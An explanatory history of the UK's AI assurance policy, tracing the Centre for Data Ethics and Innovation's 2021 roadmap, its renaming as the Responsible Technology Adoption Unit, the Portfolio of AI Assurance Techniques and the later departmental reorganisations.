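# How the UK's AI Assurance Platform grew out of earlier government work, 2021–2024

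## What is AI assurance, and which government unit promoted it?

On 6 November 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced an AI Assurance Platform, a single place where businesses could find guidance on checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. Much of its content and reasoning was already several years old and came from one government unit, which had worked on the subject since 2020. The unit was called the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) until February 2024, when it became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA).

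AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. The three verbs come from the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance*, a guide for newcomers that DSIT issued in February 2024. Measuring is gathering data on how a system functions and documents on how its makers designed and managed it. Evaluating is judging the risks and effects, for example against benchmarks in a published standard. Communicating is giving the result to the people who need it, in a report, on a dashboard or, in the longer term, through a certificate.

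The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. Investors cannot go through a company's books, so an independent accounting firm examines them and gives an opinion they can rely on. Cyber security and quality management later adopted the practice. CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), on which the later guidance builds, uses the accountants' five elements of assurance. The first is a relationship between three parties: one responsible for the thing being examined, a practitioner who examines it, and a user who relies on the result. The others are a subject that people can measure consistently, criteria to judge it by, sufficient evidence of adequate quality, and a conclusion. In a company audit, the directors are responsible for the accounts, the auditor checks them against accounting rules using invoices and bank records, and the shareholders read a signed opinion.

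AI fits this pattern less well, mainly because its criteria are less settled. Auditors check accounts against existing rules, but someone assessing whether an AI system's decision was fair must first decide what fairness means in that setting. The CDEI conceded that rules alone could not determine this and that individual judgement was also needed.

### Trust, and what justifies it

The CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance*, a blog post from April 2021, used a supermarket ready meal to illustrate the unit's central idea of justified trust, which is trust that matches the evidence of how trustworthy a thing is. A shopper's trust is a belief that the meal is safe, and it can be mistaken because trustworthiness depends on the meal itself. A shopper who trusts a contaminated meal may make somebody ill, and one who refuses a safe meal wastes good food. The roadmap treated this second error,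 unjustified mistrust, as a problem too. Shoppers can have justified trust without testing the meal in a laboratory because they can rely on food safety standards, labels, and checks on farms and factories. A footnote to the roadmap's short version referred readers to *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 Reith Lectures.

In the fourth case, the meal is bad and the shopper rightly leaves it alone. The roadmap did not name this case, though it referred to people directing "their trust or distrust accordingly". It deserves more attention, because an assurer who finds that a system is unsafe, and so stops a sale, has done the job just as well as one who clears a system for use. A government that promotes assurance to speed up the use of AI may welcome blocked sales less than approvals.

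The roadmap argued that organisations have to overcome an information problem and a communication problem to reach justified trust. The blog post's AI example shows both. An employer buys an off-the-shelf tool to help choose between job applicants. Neither the employer nor the applicants built the tool, and they may not know what data its makers trained it on.

The information problem is getting reliable evidence about the system. For example, a bias audit of a hiring tool might submit two equally qualified CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name, and compare the results. This gives evidence about bias but does not show whether the tool picks good employees. The roadmap listed three features that make AI systems harder to assess and govern than ordinary software. The systems act with some autonomy, so it is hard to hold a particular person to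 account for harm. They are complex, so users often cannot trace an output to its causes. A single system can also operate across many countries and social settings with different values. The available methods depend on the question. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a system meets a requirement, if the requirement is exact. Impact assessment is a structured judgement about harms that have not happened yet. The CDEI noted that no method can formally guarantee that a system's outputs are fair.

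The communication problem is getting the evidence to the people who must decide, in a form they can use. The tool's developers might want error rates broken down by group, while the employer has to decide whether to buy it and a rejected applicant wants to know if the process was fair. They also need a reason to trust whoever provides the evidence. Older industries handle this with certification, in which an independent body states that a product, service, organisation or person meets a set standard, and with accreditation, which formally recognises that the certifiers and testers are competent. For instance, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredits asbestos-testing laboratories. The employer needs both thorough testing and a result it can understand, because it can't learn anything from an audit that only engineers can read, and a badge with no testing behind it would lead it to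 trust the tool without good reason.

### An advisory body that never became independent

The idea for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) came from the Autumn Budget of 2017, which promised a "world-first advisory body" that would "lay the foundations for AI adoption", according to CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. A public consultation followed in June 2018. On 20 November 2018 the government published its response, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), along with terms of reference, and announced the appointment of a board under Roger Taylor.

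The CDEI was founded in 2018 and had a chair, a board and a remit by the end of that November. Its own blog post, *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021), also gives 2018. Some sources give 2019, including PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators' AI expertise*. The later date probably comes from the first work programme, in which the CDEI (2019) described 2019/20 as its "first year of operation".

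The centre's remit was to look for gaps in the governance of data and AI, agree and set out best practice, and advise ministers on what to do. It would not regulate anybody. It was an advisory committee inside the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), staffed by DCMS civil servants, and its chair had to agree each year's work with the secretary of state. The government called this arrangement interim and intended to establish the centre by Act of Parliament. In the meantime, it promised to answer the centre's substantive recommendations within six months and to lay the centre's annual report before Parliament. Some businesses that answered the consultation complained of too much focus on ethics and too little on innovation, while some charities and academics doubted that the centre could both challenge bad practice and stay close to industry.

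The CDEI's first two large reviews covered online targeting and bias in algorithmic decisions. The bias review led towards assurance because it found that organisations needed industry standards and professional services to help them deal with bias. The assurance programme began in 2020, and researchers at University College London ran four pilots with the CDEI to see how audits of AI systems worked in industry.

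The CDEI's remit changed on 10 September 2021, when the minister for media and data, John Whittingdale (2021), told Parliament in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* that its primary role would now be "operationalising government's data and AI policy". In 2018 the government had wanted a body to tell it where its rules fell short. Ministers no longer planned a statutory footing "at this time", and they dropped the separate reporting to Parliament. A refreshed advisory board took over, with Edwina Dunn as interim chair. The assurance programme had begun under the old remit, but the roadmap came out three months after the change, so the roadmap and everything the programme published afterwards came from a unit whose job was to deliver government policy.

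### The move into DSIT and the end of the board

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created DSIT in February 2023 to bring science and technology policy into one department, and the CDEI moved into it that year. The CDEI's advisory board lasted until September. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* broke the news later that month and linked it to the government's new interest in the risks of the most advanced AI models. In October, the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, said in a parliamentary answer, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023), that members had served fixed terms, which ended in September.

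Both accounts are partly right. "Sacked" is too strong for people whose appointments ran out, but ministers could have renewed the terms or recruited again, as they had in 2021, and chose not to. CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* (2023) show the interim chair, Neil Lawrence, opening the 5 September meeting by noting that it was the last. The board closed four days later, and ministers made no public announcement. One member told The Record that the board had expected to continue and learned otherwise at short notice, around August. Lawrence said that nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand. Officials would now consult individual experts when they wanted them, instead of a board recruited through the public appointments process.

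A former senior CDEI official told The Record that staff had at first assumed the centre would get a statutory footing or arm's-length status. By the time the centre was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, the official said, the government was no longer "invested in what we were doing". The 2021 statement had already shelved the statutory plan, and in 2023 the centre also lost its panel of outside members, which had kept minutes. At the panel's last meeting, members praised the assurance work and expressed concern about whether the department would keep supporting the CDEI among its other AI priorities.

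### The new name

On 6 February 2024 the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The UK government's official notice, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024), gave one reason, that the new name would "more accurately reflect its mission". That mission was to develop tools and techniques to help public and private organisations adopt AI responsibly, in support of DSIT's wider aim of economic growth. Michelle Donelan (2024), the science and technology secretary, gave Parliament the same reason that day in a written statement on the government's plans for AI regulation. She also said that DSIT would no longer keep the Office for AI as a separate brand, because AI had become central to the whole department's work. The office had begun as a joint unit of DCMS and the business department to encourage the use of AI.

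The unit's descriptions of itself suggest that only its name changed. In *Championing responsible innovation* (September 2023), CDEI offered organisations "confidence that AI and data-driven technology work the way they expect". The renaming notice repeated the phrase but shortened "technology" to "tech". Answering a parliamentary question in October 2025 (*Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*), DSIT minister Ian Murray said that the rebrand had left the unit's remit unchanged, though its functions had evolved between 2018 and January 2025.

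*This is not a drill*, a post by the law firm Slaughter and May on guidance that the unit published in March 2024, says the new name "arguably hints at" a move from a plainly pro-innovation policy towards one that also took safety seriously. Government policy was moving slightly in that direction. Donelan's statement mentioned early thinking about binding requirements for developers of the most capable general-purpose systems. But the new name is poor evidence of the move. It dropped the word "ethics" and added "adoption", and the notice mentioned growth but not safety, which was the responsibility of a separate body, the AI Safety Institute. The firm itself noted that assurance was not new to the unit.

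Murray's answer is right about February 2024, but narrow. The word "adoption" was already in the Budget in 2017, and the unit's shift from advising the government to carrying out its policy dates from September 2021, more than two years before the new name.

### The split of 2025 and the abolition of DSIT

The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA) kept its new name for less than a year. On 22 January 2025, eleven weeks after DSIT announced the platform, the unit reported in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) that the department was dividing its work and staff among three teams. Work for the public sector, including algorithmic transparency, went to the Government Digital Service, which runs the state's online services. The public attitudes researchers joined the Digital Inclusion team, and assurance went to the new AI Opportunities Unit. The stated aim was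 to put specialists close to the people driving adoption, but the split left the assurance programme without a unit of its own.

Eighteen months later, in July 2026, Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished DSIT too as he formed his first cabinet. Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026), first published on 20 July and updated the next day, reported Downing Street's confirmation. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) officially listed the transfers of responsibility on 22 July. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute (the renamed Safety Institute) went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. A new AI Taskforce would serve the prime minister directly. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and the Government Digital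 Service went to DCMS, where the CDEI had started in 2018.

The government argued that technology underlies every part of the economy and should not have its own department. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the think tank Institute for Government, Heloise Dunlop called breaking up DSIT a mistake, partly because it had been able to look at AI as a whole and had only just settled in.

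The official list did not mention assurance. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, cited Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the Government Digital Service, in reporting that the business department would take on AI adoption and preparedness. That would make it the department most likely to take on a programme aimed at private companies, but this is an inference. In the week of the reshuffle, BCS, the professional body for IT, was launching a government-backed consortium to turn AI auditing into a recognised profession. Claire Penketh, head of policy development at BCS, wrote that it was still waiting to hear which department the consortium would belong to. Two weeks after DSIT was abolished, the Commons science committee was asking three secretaries of state where its civil servants would go, according to Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed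 in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*.

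## What did the 2021 roadmap find missing, and what did it propose?

The CDEI published its roadmap on 8 December 2021, in a short version for decision makers and an extended version with the full reasoning. It covered the assurance ecosystem, the CDEI's term for the buyers, suppliers, regulators, standards bodies, professions and researchers involved in assurance. The CDEI thought most of these groups already existed in the UK but were not yet working together.

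In its launch press release, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation publishes world first roadmap*, the CDEI said the roadmap answered calls from industry and public bodies for "an ecosystem of tools and services" to manage AI's risks. The only UK public body the release named was the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on conduct in public office.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* (2020), the committee had instead recommended a "regulatory assurance body", an independent public body that would look for gaps in regulation and advise regulators on AI. It wanted the CDEI to do this job on a statutory footing. It also called for compulsory, published impact assessments and for ethical requirements in the government's contracts with AI suppliers. Its recommendations did not mention a market of firms selling audits. The CDEI had described the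 committee's position more accurately in April 2021, as a call for "better coordination".

DCMS, the CDEI's parent department, told the committee in its *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021) that ministers were still deciding the CDEI's future functions. It left the search for regulatory gaps to groups of regulators. In response to the call for compulsory impact assessments, it pointed to a set of questions in existing guidance for officials.

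The idea of a market came from the CDEI's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), which called for outside standards and services to deal with bias. The CDEI reasoned that not every organisation could support such specialised work itself, and that regulators in some sectors might require independent audits. It suggested licensed auditors, or qualifications for people with the right skills. When it published the review, the CDEI announced its assurance programme to get such services started, and it was already saying that they could bring growth as well as fairness.

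### Checking against a standard, or asking open questions

The CDEI developed its ideas in three blog posts in April 2021. The first made the general case for assurance. The second, *User needs for AI assurance* (2021), discussed the different people who rely on it. The CDEI wrote that developers and the executives who buy from them may both want a fair system, but each would like the other to be accountable for it. The developer of a hiring tool can say the employer must use it correctly, while the employer can say the developer must make it work. The CDEI thought both might be responsible, and that regulators had not yet given the guidance needed to settle the matter.

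In the third post, *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), the CDEI divided assurance techniques into two families. Compliance assurance compares a system, organisation or person with a set standard. For example, an auditor might check whether a company handles personal data lawfully, or a body might award a kitemark to a safe product. Risk assurance is an open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what harm it might do. Before using software to decide which families a social worker should visit, a council might carry out an impact assessment to work out who could suffer from a wrong prediction. The CDEI also put bias audits in this family, despite the word "audit", because the auditor has to decide what to look for.

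The CDEI thought that people were confusing impact assessments with audits. Some expected impact assessments to establish compliance, which made them long and burdensome, while others expected audits to answer broad ethical questions. It suggested using compliance checks for basic quality and safety problems that occur in every setting, and impact assessments for issues specific to one setting. A developer could look for bias internally and then have an outside body test the result.

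Compliance assurance depends on independent third parties to set the standard and check against it. In risk assurance, a third party may bring expertise, but the CDEI did not consider independence essential. This difference affected the market the CDEI hoped to build. The main barrier to compliance assurance was a lack of accepted standards, and until those existed, outside firms could mostly sell risk assurance, where their independence mattered less. By December the CDEI emphasized independence more, writing that companies' assurances about their own systems would often be too weak to justify trust.

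Four days after the third post, the European Commission proposed its AI Act. The CDEI responded in a blog post, *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act highlights the need…* (2021). Under the draft, outside bodies would assess remote biometric identification and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Providers of other high-risk systems, in fields such as education and law enforcement, would assess themselves. The CDEI considered this closer to risk assurance, because a provider would have to judge, for instance, whether its training data was "sufficiently representative". The maximum fine was €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The CDEI worried that vague requirements and heavy penalties would burden small firms most, and argued that these firms would need assurance services that did not yet exist. British companies selling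 in the EU would have to follow the same rules.

In September 2021 the UK government's *National AI Strategy* listed the roadmap among its actions for the next three months.

### Six gaps and the proposed remedies

The CDEI based the roadmap on desk research, comparisons with other industries, workshops, interviews and pilot projects. It did not count the firms selling AI assurance or measure what their customers spent, so its description of the market as small and scattered is an informed judgement. The roadmap set out six priorities.

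| Priority | Problem found | Remedy proposed | What the CDEI undertook to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Little demand, mostly about risks to reputation | Organisations learn what the risks are and which ones they answer for | Work with public bodies, hold workshops on a shared plan, publish a guide to assurance |
| Market | A young, fragmented market that mostly serves developers | Government, regulators and companies fill skills gaps and improve incentives | Explain the range of tools in the guide, bring practitioners together |
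| Standards | Many competing efforts, few of them useful for assurance | Standards bodies agree on ways to measure risks such as bias and on how to manage AI | Advise on a pilot AI Standards Hub, encourage standards for particular sectors |
| Professionalisation | No clear model for an assurance profession | Existing professional and accreditation bodies develop one together | Hold forums and explore pilots with those bodies |
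| Regulation | Good work by a few regulators only | Regulators turn their concerns about AI into requirements that others can check | Advise regulators, and advise ministers on AI governance and data protection reform |
| Independent research | Weak links between researchers and industry | Companies make room for outside researchers | Bring the two together and show where they need to cooperate |

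The undertakings in the last column were modest. Every entry in the CDEI's own version of this table begins with "enable", "convene", "influence" or "advise". That suited a unit with no power over companies or regulators, but it left most of the remedies to others. The more concrete commitments included the guide, a forum on accreditation, and work with police forces, local authorities and defence organisations to build assurance into their projects.

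### Who wants assurance, and why

In the extended version, the CDEI sorted the members of the ecosystem into four groups. The AI supply chain includes the developers who build a system, the executives who buy it, the staff who work with it and the people it affects. Assurance providers gather and judge the evidence. Researchers, journalists and activists look for problems from outside. Governments, regulators, and standards, professional and accreditation bodies provide what the CDEI called supporting structures, mainly by setting requirements. One organisation can have several roles. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, issues guidance on AI and also audits organisations that use it.

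The CDEI listed what each of these parties does to show that a system is trustworthy, and the entry for the people affected by a system is "N/A". They need to understand enough to exercise their rights, but they do not commission assurance and have little say in what it covers.

The CDEI found that demand for AI assurance in 2021 came mainly from organisations worried about their reputations, though some developers were also acting on their own initiative. Organisations with that worry can pay for the checks that will look good and skip the rest, which the CDEI called "ethics washing". For example, a company that fears headlines about racial bias might order a bias audit of its hiring tool but never check whether the tool can distinguish good candidates from bad ones. The CDEI proposed making assurance useful enough that organisations would want it, defining clear requirements across all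 the relevant risks, and holding organisations to them.

The roadmap also proposed a market of outside providers, large and small, because companies have a business interest in the results of their own checks and often lack the skills to do them. Testing a model takes data scientists, checking legal compliance takes auditors, and planning for harms takes risk specialists. In some industries, though, it makes sense to keep the work in-house, as banks do when managing the risks of their financial models.

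Outside providers can also have conflicts of interest, which the CDEI listed among the tensions that persist even in mature ecosystems. It gave two examples of failure. Volkswagen programmed its cars to show false emissions figures in tests, and before the 2008 financial crisis credit rating agencies gave their highest ratings to securities built on risky mortgages. The issuers of those securities paid the agencies' fees. An AI company that hires its own auditor creates the same problem. The CDEI relied on accreditation and professional standards to keep assurers honest, and did not propose another way to pay for audits.

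Assurers also need access to systems and data, but the CDEI expected some companies to refuse outside audits to protect trade secrets. Testing for unfair treatment can require data on characteristics such as race and sex, but good privacy practice is to collect as little personal data as possible. The CDEI said only that people would have to strike a balance in each case.

### Standards first, then a profession

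The CDEI gave most detail on technical standards, which are agreed, published ways of doing or measuring something. It described four kinds. Foundational standards define terms, process standards describe good management, measurement standards specify how to measure something, and performance standards set the acceptable level. For bias in a hiring tool, a measurement standard would specify how to compare the tool's results for different groups of applicants, and a performance standard would set the largest acceptable difference.

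The CDEI doubted that people would ever agree on performance standards for everything, because acceptable risk differs between a hospital and a marketing department, for example. It therefore wanted standards bodies to start with process and measurement standards. Early sustainability schemes had similarly certified farming practices, which inspectors can see more easily than environmental effects. For AI, the most promising process standard was ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, which was still in development.

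Bias was hard to measure consistently because researchers had proposed many definitions of it and written software to apply them. Two auditors could apply different measures to the same system and both report correct results. The CDEI wanted standards bodies to settle on fewer, well-defined measures and leave regulators or industry bodies to decide how much bias was acceptable in a given setting. It admitted that AI "auditing" without accepted standards was closer to advice, because it relied heavily on the auditor's judgement. Certification without a standard could be worse, because it might give buyers false confidence.

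Even a good test can show only that a system meets its requirements, not that the requirements were the right ones. The CDEI noted that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. It therefore combined tests with process standards and impact assessments.

The plan for a profession depended on standards too. Accreditation can apply to individual assurers, to the firms they work for or to a particular service, such as a certification scheme. The CDEI thought accrediting services was the practical first step, because it needs agreement in only one area. Even this requires a standard for the scheme to certify against. The CDEI did not want compulsory accreditation for everybody, because that could shut out new firms. It named the accreditation service UKAS, the IT body BCS and the accountants' institute ICAEW as possible partners, and said it was too early to choose a model.

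Regulators had a part in creating standards as well as enforcing them, but some already dealing with AI had little expertise in it. The CDEI asked regulators to make their concerns "assurable", meaning specific enough for others to check. It pointed to the ICO, which was developing a framework for auditing AI, and to the medicines regulator, which was updating its rules for software used as a medical device. In return, a working assurance market would cover routine checks, freeing regulators to concentrate on risky or novel cases.

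The CDEI's main example of independent research was Joy Buolamwini's work at MIT, which was critical to uncovering racial and gender bias in AI services from companies including Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. The CDEI wanted companies to open more of their systems to independent researchers and to adopt the cyber security practice of providing a safe way to report flaws, sometimes with a reward known as a bug bounty.

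### The five-year vision and the cyber security analogy

The CDEI wanted the UK to have "a thriving and effective AI assurance ecosystem within the next 5 years". Counted from publication, that deadline is 8 December 2026. Established professional services firms and start-ups would sell assurance and, together with public bodies, independently verify whether AI systems did what their makers claimed. The CDEI did not say how to tell whether the ecosystem was thriving, and it set no targets for the number of firms, their sales or the share of AI systems they would assess.

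The roadmap suggested that the new AI assurance industry could be worth "multiple billions" if it grew as cyber security had. In a post on launch day, *Enabling trustworthy innovation by assuring AI systems* (2021), the CDEI called the UK's cyber security industry an example of a mature assurance ecosystem. In 2019 that industry had 43,000 full-time staff and was worth almost £4 billion to the economy. The extended roadmap added a comparison with the UK's smaller data assurance industry, which had 890 firms and 30,000 staff.

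The cyber security figures are a poor guide to the size of an assurance market. They cover the whole industry, much of which sells protection, such as software that blocks attacks and teams that respond to them. Only part of it sells assessments of whether a system is secure. The CDEI blurred this difference when its press release referred to "the £4 billion cyber assurance industry". A comparable figure for AI would have to include the people who fix AI systems as well as those who check them.

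The international cyber security standard ISO/IEC 27001 grew out of a British one, and the CDEI hoped that the UK could shape AI standards in the same way. Because ISO/IEC 27001 is a management standard, its history supports the CDEI's decision to begin with a management standard for AI. That history is less useful as a guide to measurement, because AI assurers in 2021 had no agreed measure of fairness and the CDEI thought a universal standard for fairness very unlikely.

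The customers' incentives differ too. A company with poor security may lose its own money and data, so it has a reason to pay for checks even when nobody requires them. If a hiring tool is biased, the rejected applicants bear most of the harm, but they don't decide whether to buy an audit.

Barrance, Kazim and colleagues made a related criticism in *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2022), a review article in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the comparisons with cyber security and accounting understated how complex and new AI assurance is. Both older industries have established rules and certificates and a narrower field to cover. AI also changes quickly, while standards take years to write, so a standard might be outdated soon after publication. This last point applies more to measurement standards than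 to management standards, which cover how an organisation handles risk and depend less on a particular technique.

All six authors worked for Holistic AI, which the extended roadmap had named as an example of a risk assessment provider. Three were also affiliated with University College London, whose researchers had run the CDEI's pilots. These ties gave them practical knowledge of the field and a commercial interest in it. For example, they pointed out that until certification existed, an assurer was in effect taking on the risk if a system failed. They wanted a way to share that risk with the developer, which would address a real problem and also benefit their employer. The article mostly summarises the roadmap and does not test whether the CDEI had described the market correctly.

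### A market alongside regulation

Chris Philp, the technology minister, wrote in his foreword to the roadmap that the government wanted "a market-based complement to more formal regulation". This plan depended on companies wanting to buy assessments, but the CDEI itself had found limited demand.

The government also created little demand for AI assurance. Officials and private suppliers had told the Committee on Standards in Public Life that tenders and contracts for AI did not usually cover ethics. The committee also heard that public bodies too often treated impact assessments as a formality to complete after approving a project.

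The CDEI had seen that law could create demand. Its bias review noted that data protection law, with its large fines, had made senior managers pay attention and had produced a "significant supporting ecosystem" of guidance and consultancy. Barrance and colleagues pointed to a newer example, a New York City law requiring annual bias audits of automated hiring tools from January 2023, and expected some employers to audit tools they used elsewhere too. They also thought researchers would get proper access to companies' systems only if the law required it or the industry's culture changed. In the CDEI's press release for the launch, the trade association techUK welcomed the roadmap but asked for checks that were proportionate and in line with existing rules.

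The CDEI argued that an assurance ecosystem that relied on any one party would be unstable. Regulators alone could not carry out enough checks, which would hold back innovation, and a system that depended on developers assessing themselves would lack the bodies that decide what good practice is. The CDEI also defended the government's reluctance to set detailed rules early, because ministers might set standards too low or follow popular feeling, and some questions of fairness might not be for the state to decide. It expected most organisations to pay for assurance mainly because they wanted to know that their systems worked. Public trust, legal duties and clearer requirements from regulators would add to the demand.

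This answer is convincing where the buyer bears the loss. A bank that buys fraud-detection software loses money if the software misses fraud, so the bank has good reason to pay for a test. The answer is much weaker where the loss falls on somebody else, as with the rejected job applicant. A voluntary market would therefore probably produce plenty of evidence about whether AI systems work and too little about whether they treat people fairly, the concern that had led the CDEI to assurance.

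The plan could fill that gap only if regulators set requirements or public bodies insisted on assurance when they bought AI. The CDEI could only advise the regulators. It promised to develop assurance with its public sector partners, including for systems they bought from outside suppliers, but it did not propose a general purchasing rule like the one the committee had recommended. The government's white paper on AI, promised for 2022 and published in 2023, would address what regulators would do.

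## How did the Portfolio and the Introduction turn the roadmap into guidance?

After publishing the roadmap, the CDEI spent a year asking companies what kept them from using AI assurance. Its *Industry temperature check*, published in December 2022, drew on two ministerial roundtables (one for AI developers and one for firms that sell assurance), a symposium held with the trade association techUK, interviews with companies of various sizes, and an online survey that 41 people answered.

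The survey covered recruitment, finance, and connected and automated vehicles. According to the CDEI's *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022), the post that launched the report, the main risks are discrimination in recruitment, fraud and cyberattack in finance, and danger to life on the roads. Respondents chose the three most pressing barriers in their sector, and the CDEI graded the results.

| Barrier | Recruitment | Finance | Automated vehicles |
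|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge or skills | High | High | High |
| Not knowing which techniques exist | Medium | High | Low |
| Lack of demand | High | Medium | High |
| Uncertainty about regulation | Not identified | High | Low |
| No way to get recognition for assurance work | Not identified | Low | High |

These grades are rough. The CDEI did not say how many of the 41 respondents came from each sector or how many votes made a barrier "high", and it warned that the recruitment sample was smaller. Its summary table also differs in places from the tables for each sector. For example, not knowing which standards exist is a medium priority for vehicles in one table and a high priority in the other.

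The CDEI based its next step, the Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques, on the second row of the table. *From principles to practice* (2023), which announced the Portfolio, explained that even companies wanting to check their systems often did not know what techniques existed. This was true of finance but not a good description of automated vehicles. In recruitment, many companies bought their AI tools and assumed that the supplier had already checked them, so a list of techniques was little use to them.

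Companies had also asked for regulators to explain which techniques would help them comply with the law, and for accreditation or certification of outside assurers, whose quality they found hard to judge. Both depended on other bodies, but the CDEI could produce a collection of examples itself.

### Five principles and the tools to meet them

In March 2023, between the survey and the Portfolio, the government published its white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set five principles for AI in every sector:

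- **Safety, security and robustness:** systems should work safely and reliably, and organisations should keep checking for risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to get suitable information about a system and its decisions.
- **Fairness:** systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance:** it should be clear who answers for a system.
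- **Contestability and redress:** people should, where appropriate, be able to challenge a harmful decision.

The government called these principles the "what", the outcomes that AI systems should achieve. The "how" was tools such as assurance techniques and technical standards. Existing regulators would interpret the principles in their own sectors. Because there was no new AI law, the government relied heavily on these tools to put the principles into practice.

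Neither the principle of fairness nor a bias audit determines which differences in treatment are unfair. The white paper left that decision to regulators.

### How the Portfolio works

The Portfolio, which the white paper had promised for spring 2023, opened on 7 June. It had fourteen case studies, according to Whittaker's *AI assurance*, a post for the law firm Burges Salmon. Computer Weekly's *CDEI publishes portfolio of AI assurance techniques* listed Nvidia, Shell and the Alan Turing Institute among the contributors. In *Introducing CDEI’s Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques*, Scott invited organisations in any sector to submit more case studies for a second round that September.

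For the first round, submitters filled in techUK's 17-question form, *AI Assurance case studies*. They described the technique in up to 200 words and answered questions on their reasons for using it, its benefits and its limitations. The CDEI would then "sift and quality assure" the answers for their relevance to AI assurance, trustworthiness and the government's principles. This review covered whether a submission belonged in the collection, but not whether the technique worked. Submitters were not asked for test results or for anyone who could confirm their account.

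A published entry usually has a description, a section matching the technique to the principles, the reasons for the approach, its benefits, its limitations and some links. Readers can filter entries by type of AI, sector, principle, business function, assurance technique, and whether the approach is technical, procedural or educational.

The list of techniques has changed. DSIT's guidance page *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* defined eight in 2023, the Introduction presented six in 2024, and the search tool offered eleven in 2026.

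| Technique | What it does | 2023 page | Introduction | 2026 search tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Anticipates wider effects, for instance on equality or the environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impact evaluation | Looks back at those effects once the system is in use | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bias audit | Checks a system's data and decisions for unfair bias | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compliance audit | Reviews whether an organisation follows its own policies, outside rules and the law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
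| Certification | Has an independent body state that something meets a set standard | Yes | Not separately | Yes |
| Conformity assessment | Shows that a product meets requirements before it goes on the market | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Performance testing | Measures a system against set numerical requirements or benchmarks | Yes | Not separately | Yes |
| Formal verification | Uses mathematics to establish that a system meets stated requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
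| Risk assessment | Identifies what could go wrong, including damage to reputation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data assurance | Builds confidence that data are fit for a particular use | No | No | Yes |
| Assurance warranty | Probably a supplier's guarantee, judging by the name | No | No | Yes |

The categories overlap, since conformity assessment can include both testing and certification. The 2023 page also has a table of when to use each technique. The table does not list bias audits for the stage when a company gathers and prepares data, even though DSIT defined a bias audit as covering the data that go into a system.

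### Who wrote the entries

Two entries about New York City's law on hiring tools describe different services that an employer looking for a "bias audit" could reasonably buy. In Holistic AI's *NYC Bias Audits*, the auditor's own software calculates how often a tool selects people from each group. In BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, the company being audited does the bias testing. BABL AI's auditors then check that testing by inspecting documents, looking at samples of the data and interviewing staff, and give a result of pass, minor remediations or fail.

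BABL AI acknowledged that, under its method, companies "can still lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" without its auditors noticing.

A third entry, *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, comes from a research institute, The Alan Turing Institute. It offers security agencies a template, called a system card, for collecting evidence about an AI system they want to buy. The template covers the system's legal position, supply chain, performance, security and ethics. The institute also recommends contract clauses that require suppliers to share information, because it expects some to be reluctant.

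Most Portfolio entries seem to come from companies describing their own products or services. GOV.UK's technical page *Document type* counted 75 entries in November 2026 and listed ten as examples. Eight came from companies, including three from FairNow, and the other two came from a research institute and the Food Standards Agency. Ten examples are not a proper sample, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. *8 Advai use-cases selected for CDEI AI Assurance portal* (Carruthers, 2023) reported in December 2023 that the Portfolio had accepted eight entries from Advai, a British firm that tests AI systems. Enzai, another supplier, reported four. If all twelve are still listed, these two firms account for about one entry in six.

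Advai's eight entries also raise a question about the CDEI's description of the Portfolio as a collection of techniques in real-world use. Carruthers (2024), in *A Look at Advai's Assurance Techniques as Listed on CDEI*, explained that three were based directly on work for particular clients. Of the other five, two described the company's platform, one described its testing software, and two covered risk and compliance more generally. The article also advised readers not to assess their own work and ended by suggesting that they call Advai.

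Readers should treat each entry as a supplier's account of what it sells, though none of this makes the entries false. Suppliers know their methods best, and a small government unit could not have tested them all.

The Portfolio has also grown slowly in recent years. A later, undated post by Whittaker in *AI assurance techniques* listed 72 entries. It was written while the RTA still existed, so before late January 2025. By November 2026, the Portfolio had gained only about three more.

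### What the Introduction told organisations to do

On 12 February 2024, six days after the CDEI took its new name, the UK government published the *Introduction to AI assurance*, the first in a series of guides. *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, the next in the series, gave guidance for a single sector and repeated the division between "what" and "how".

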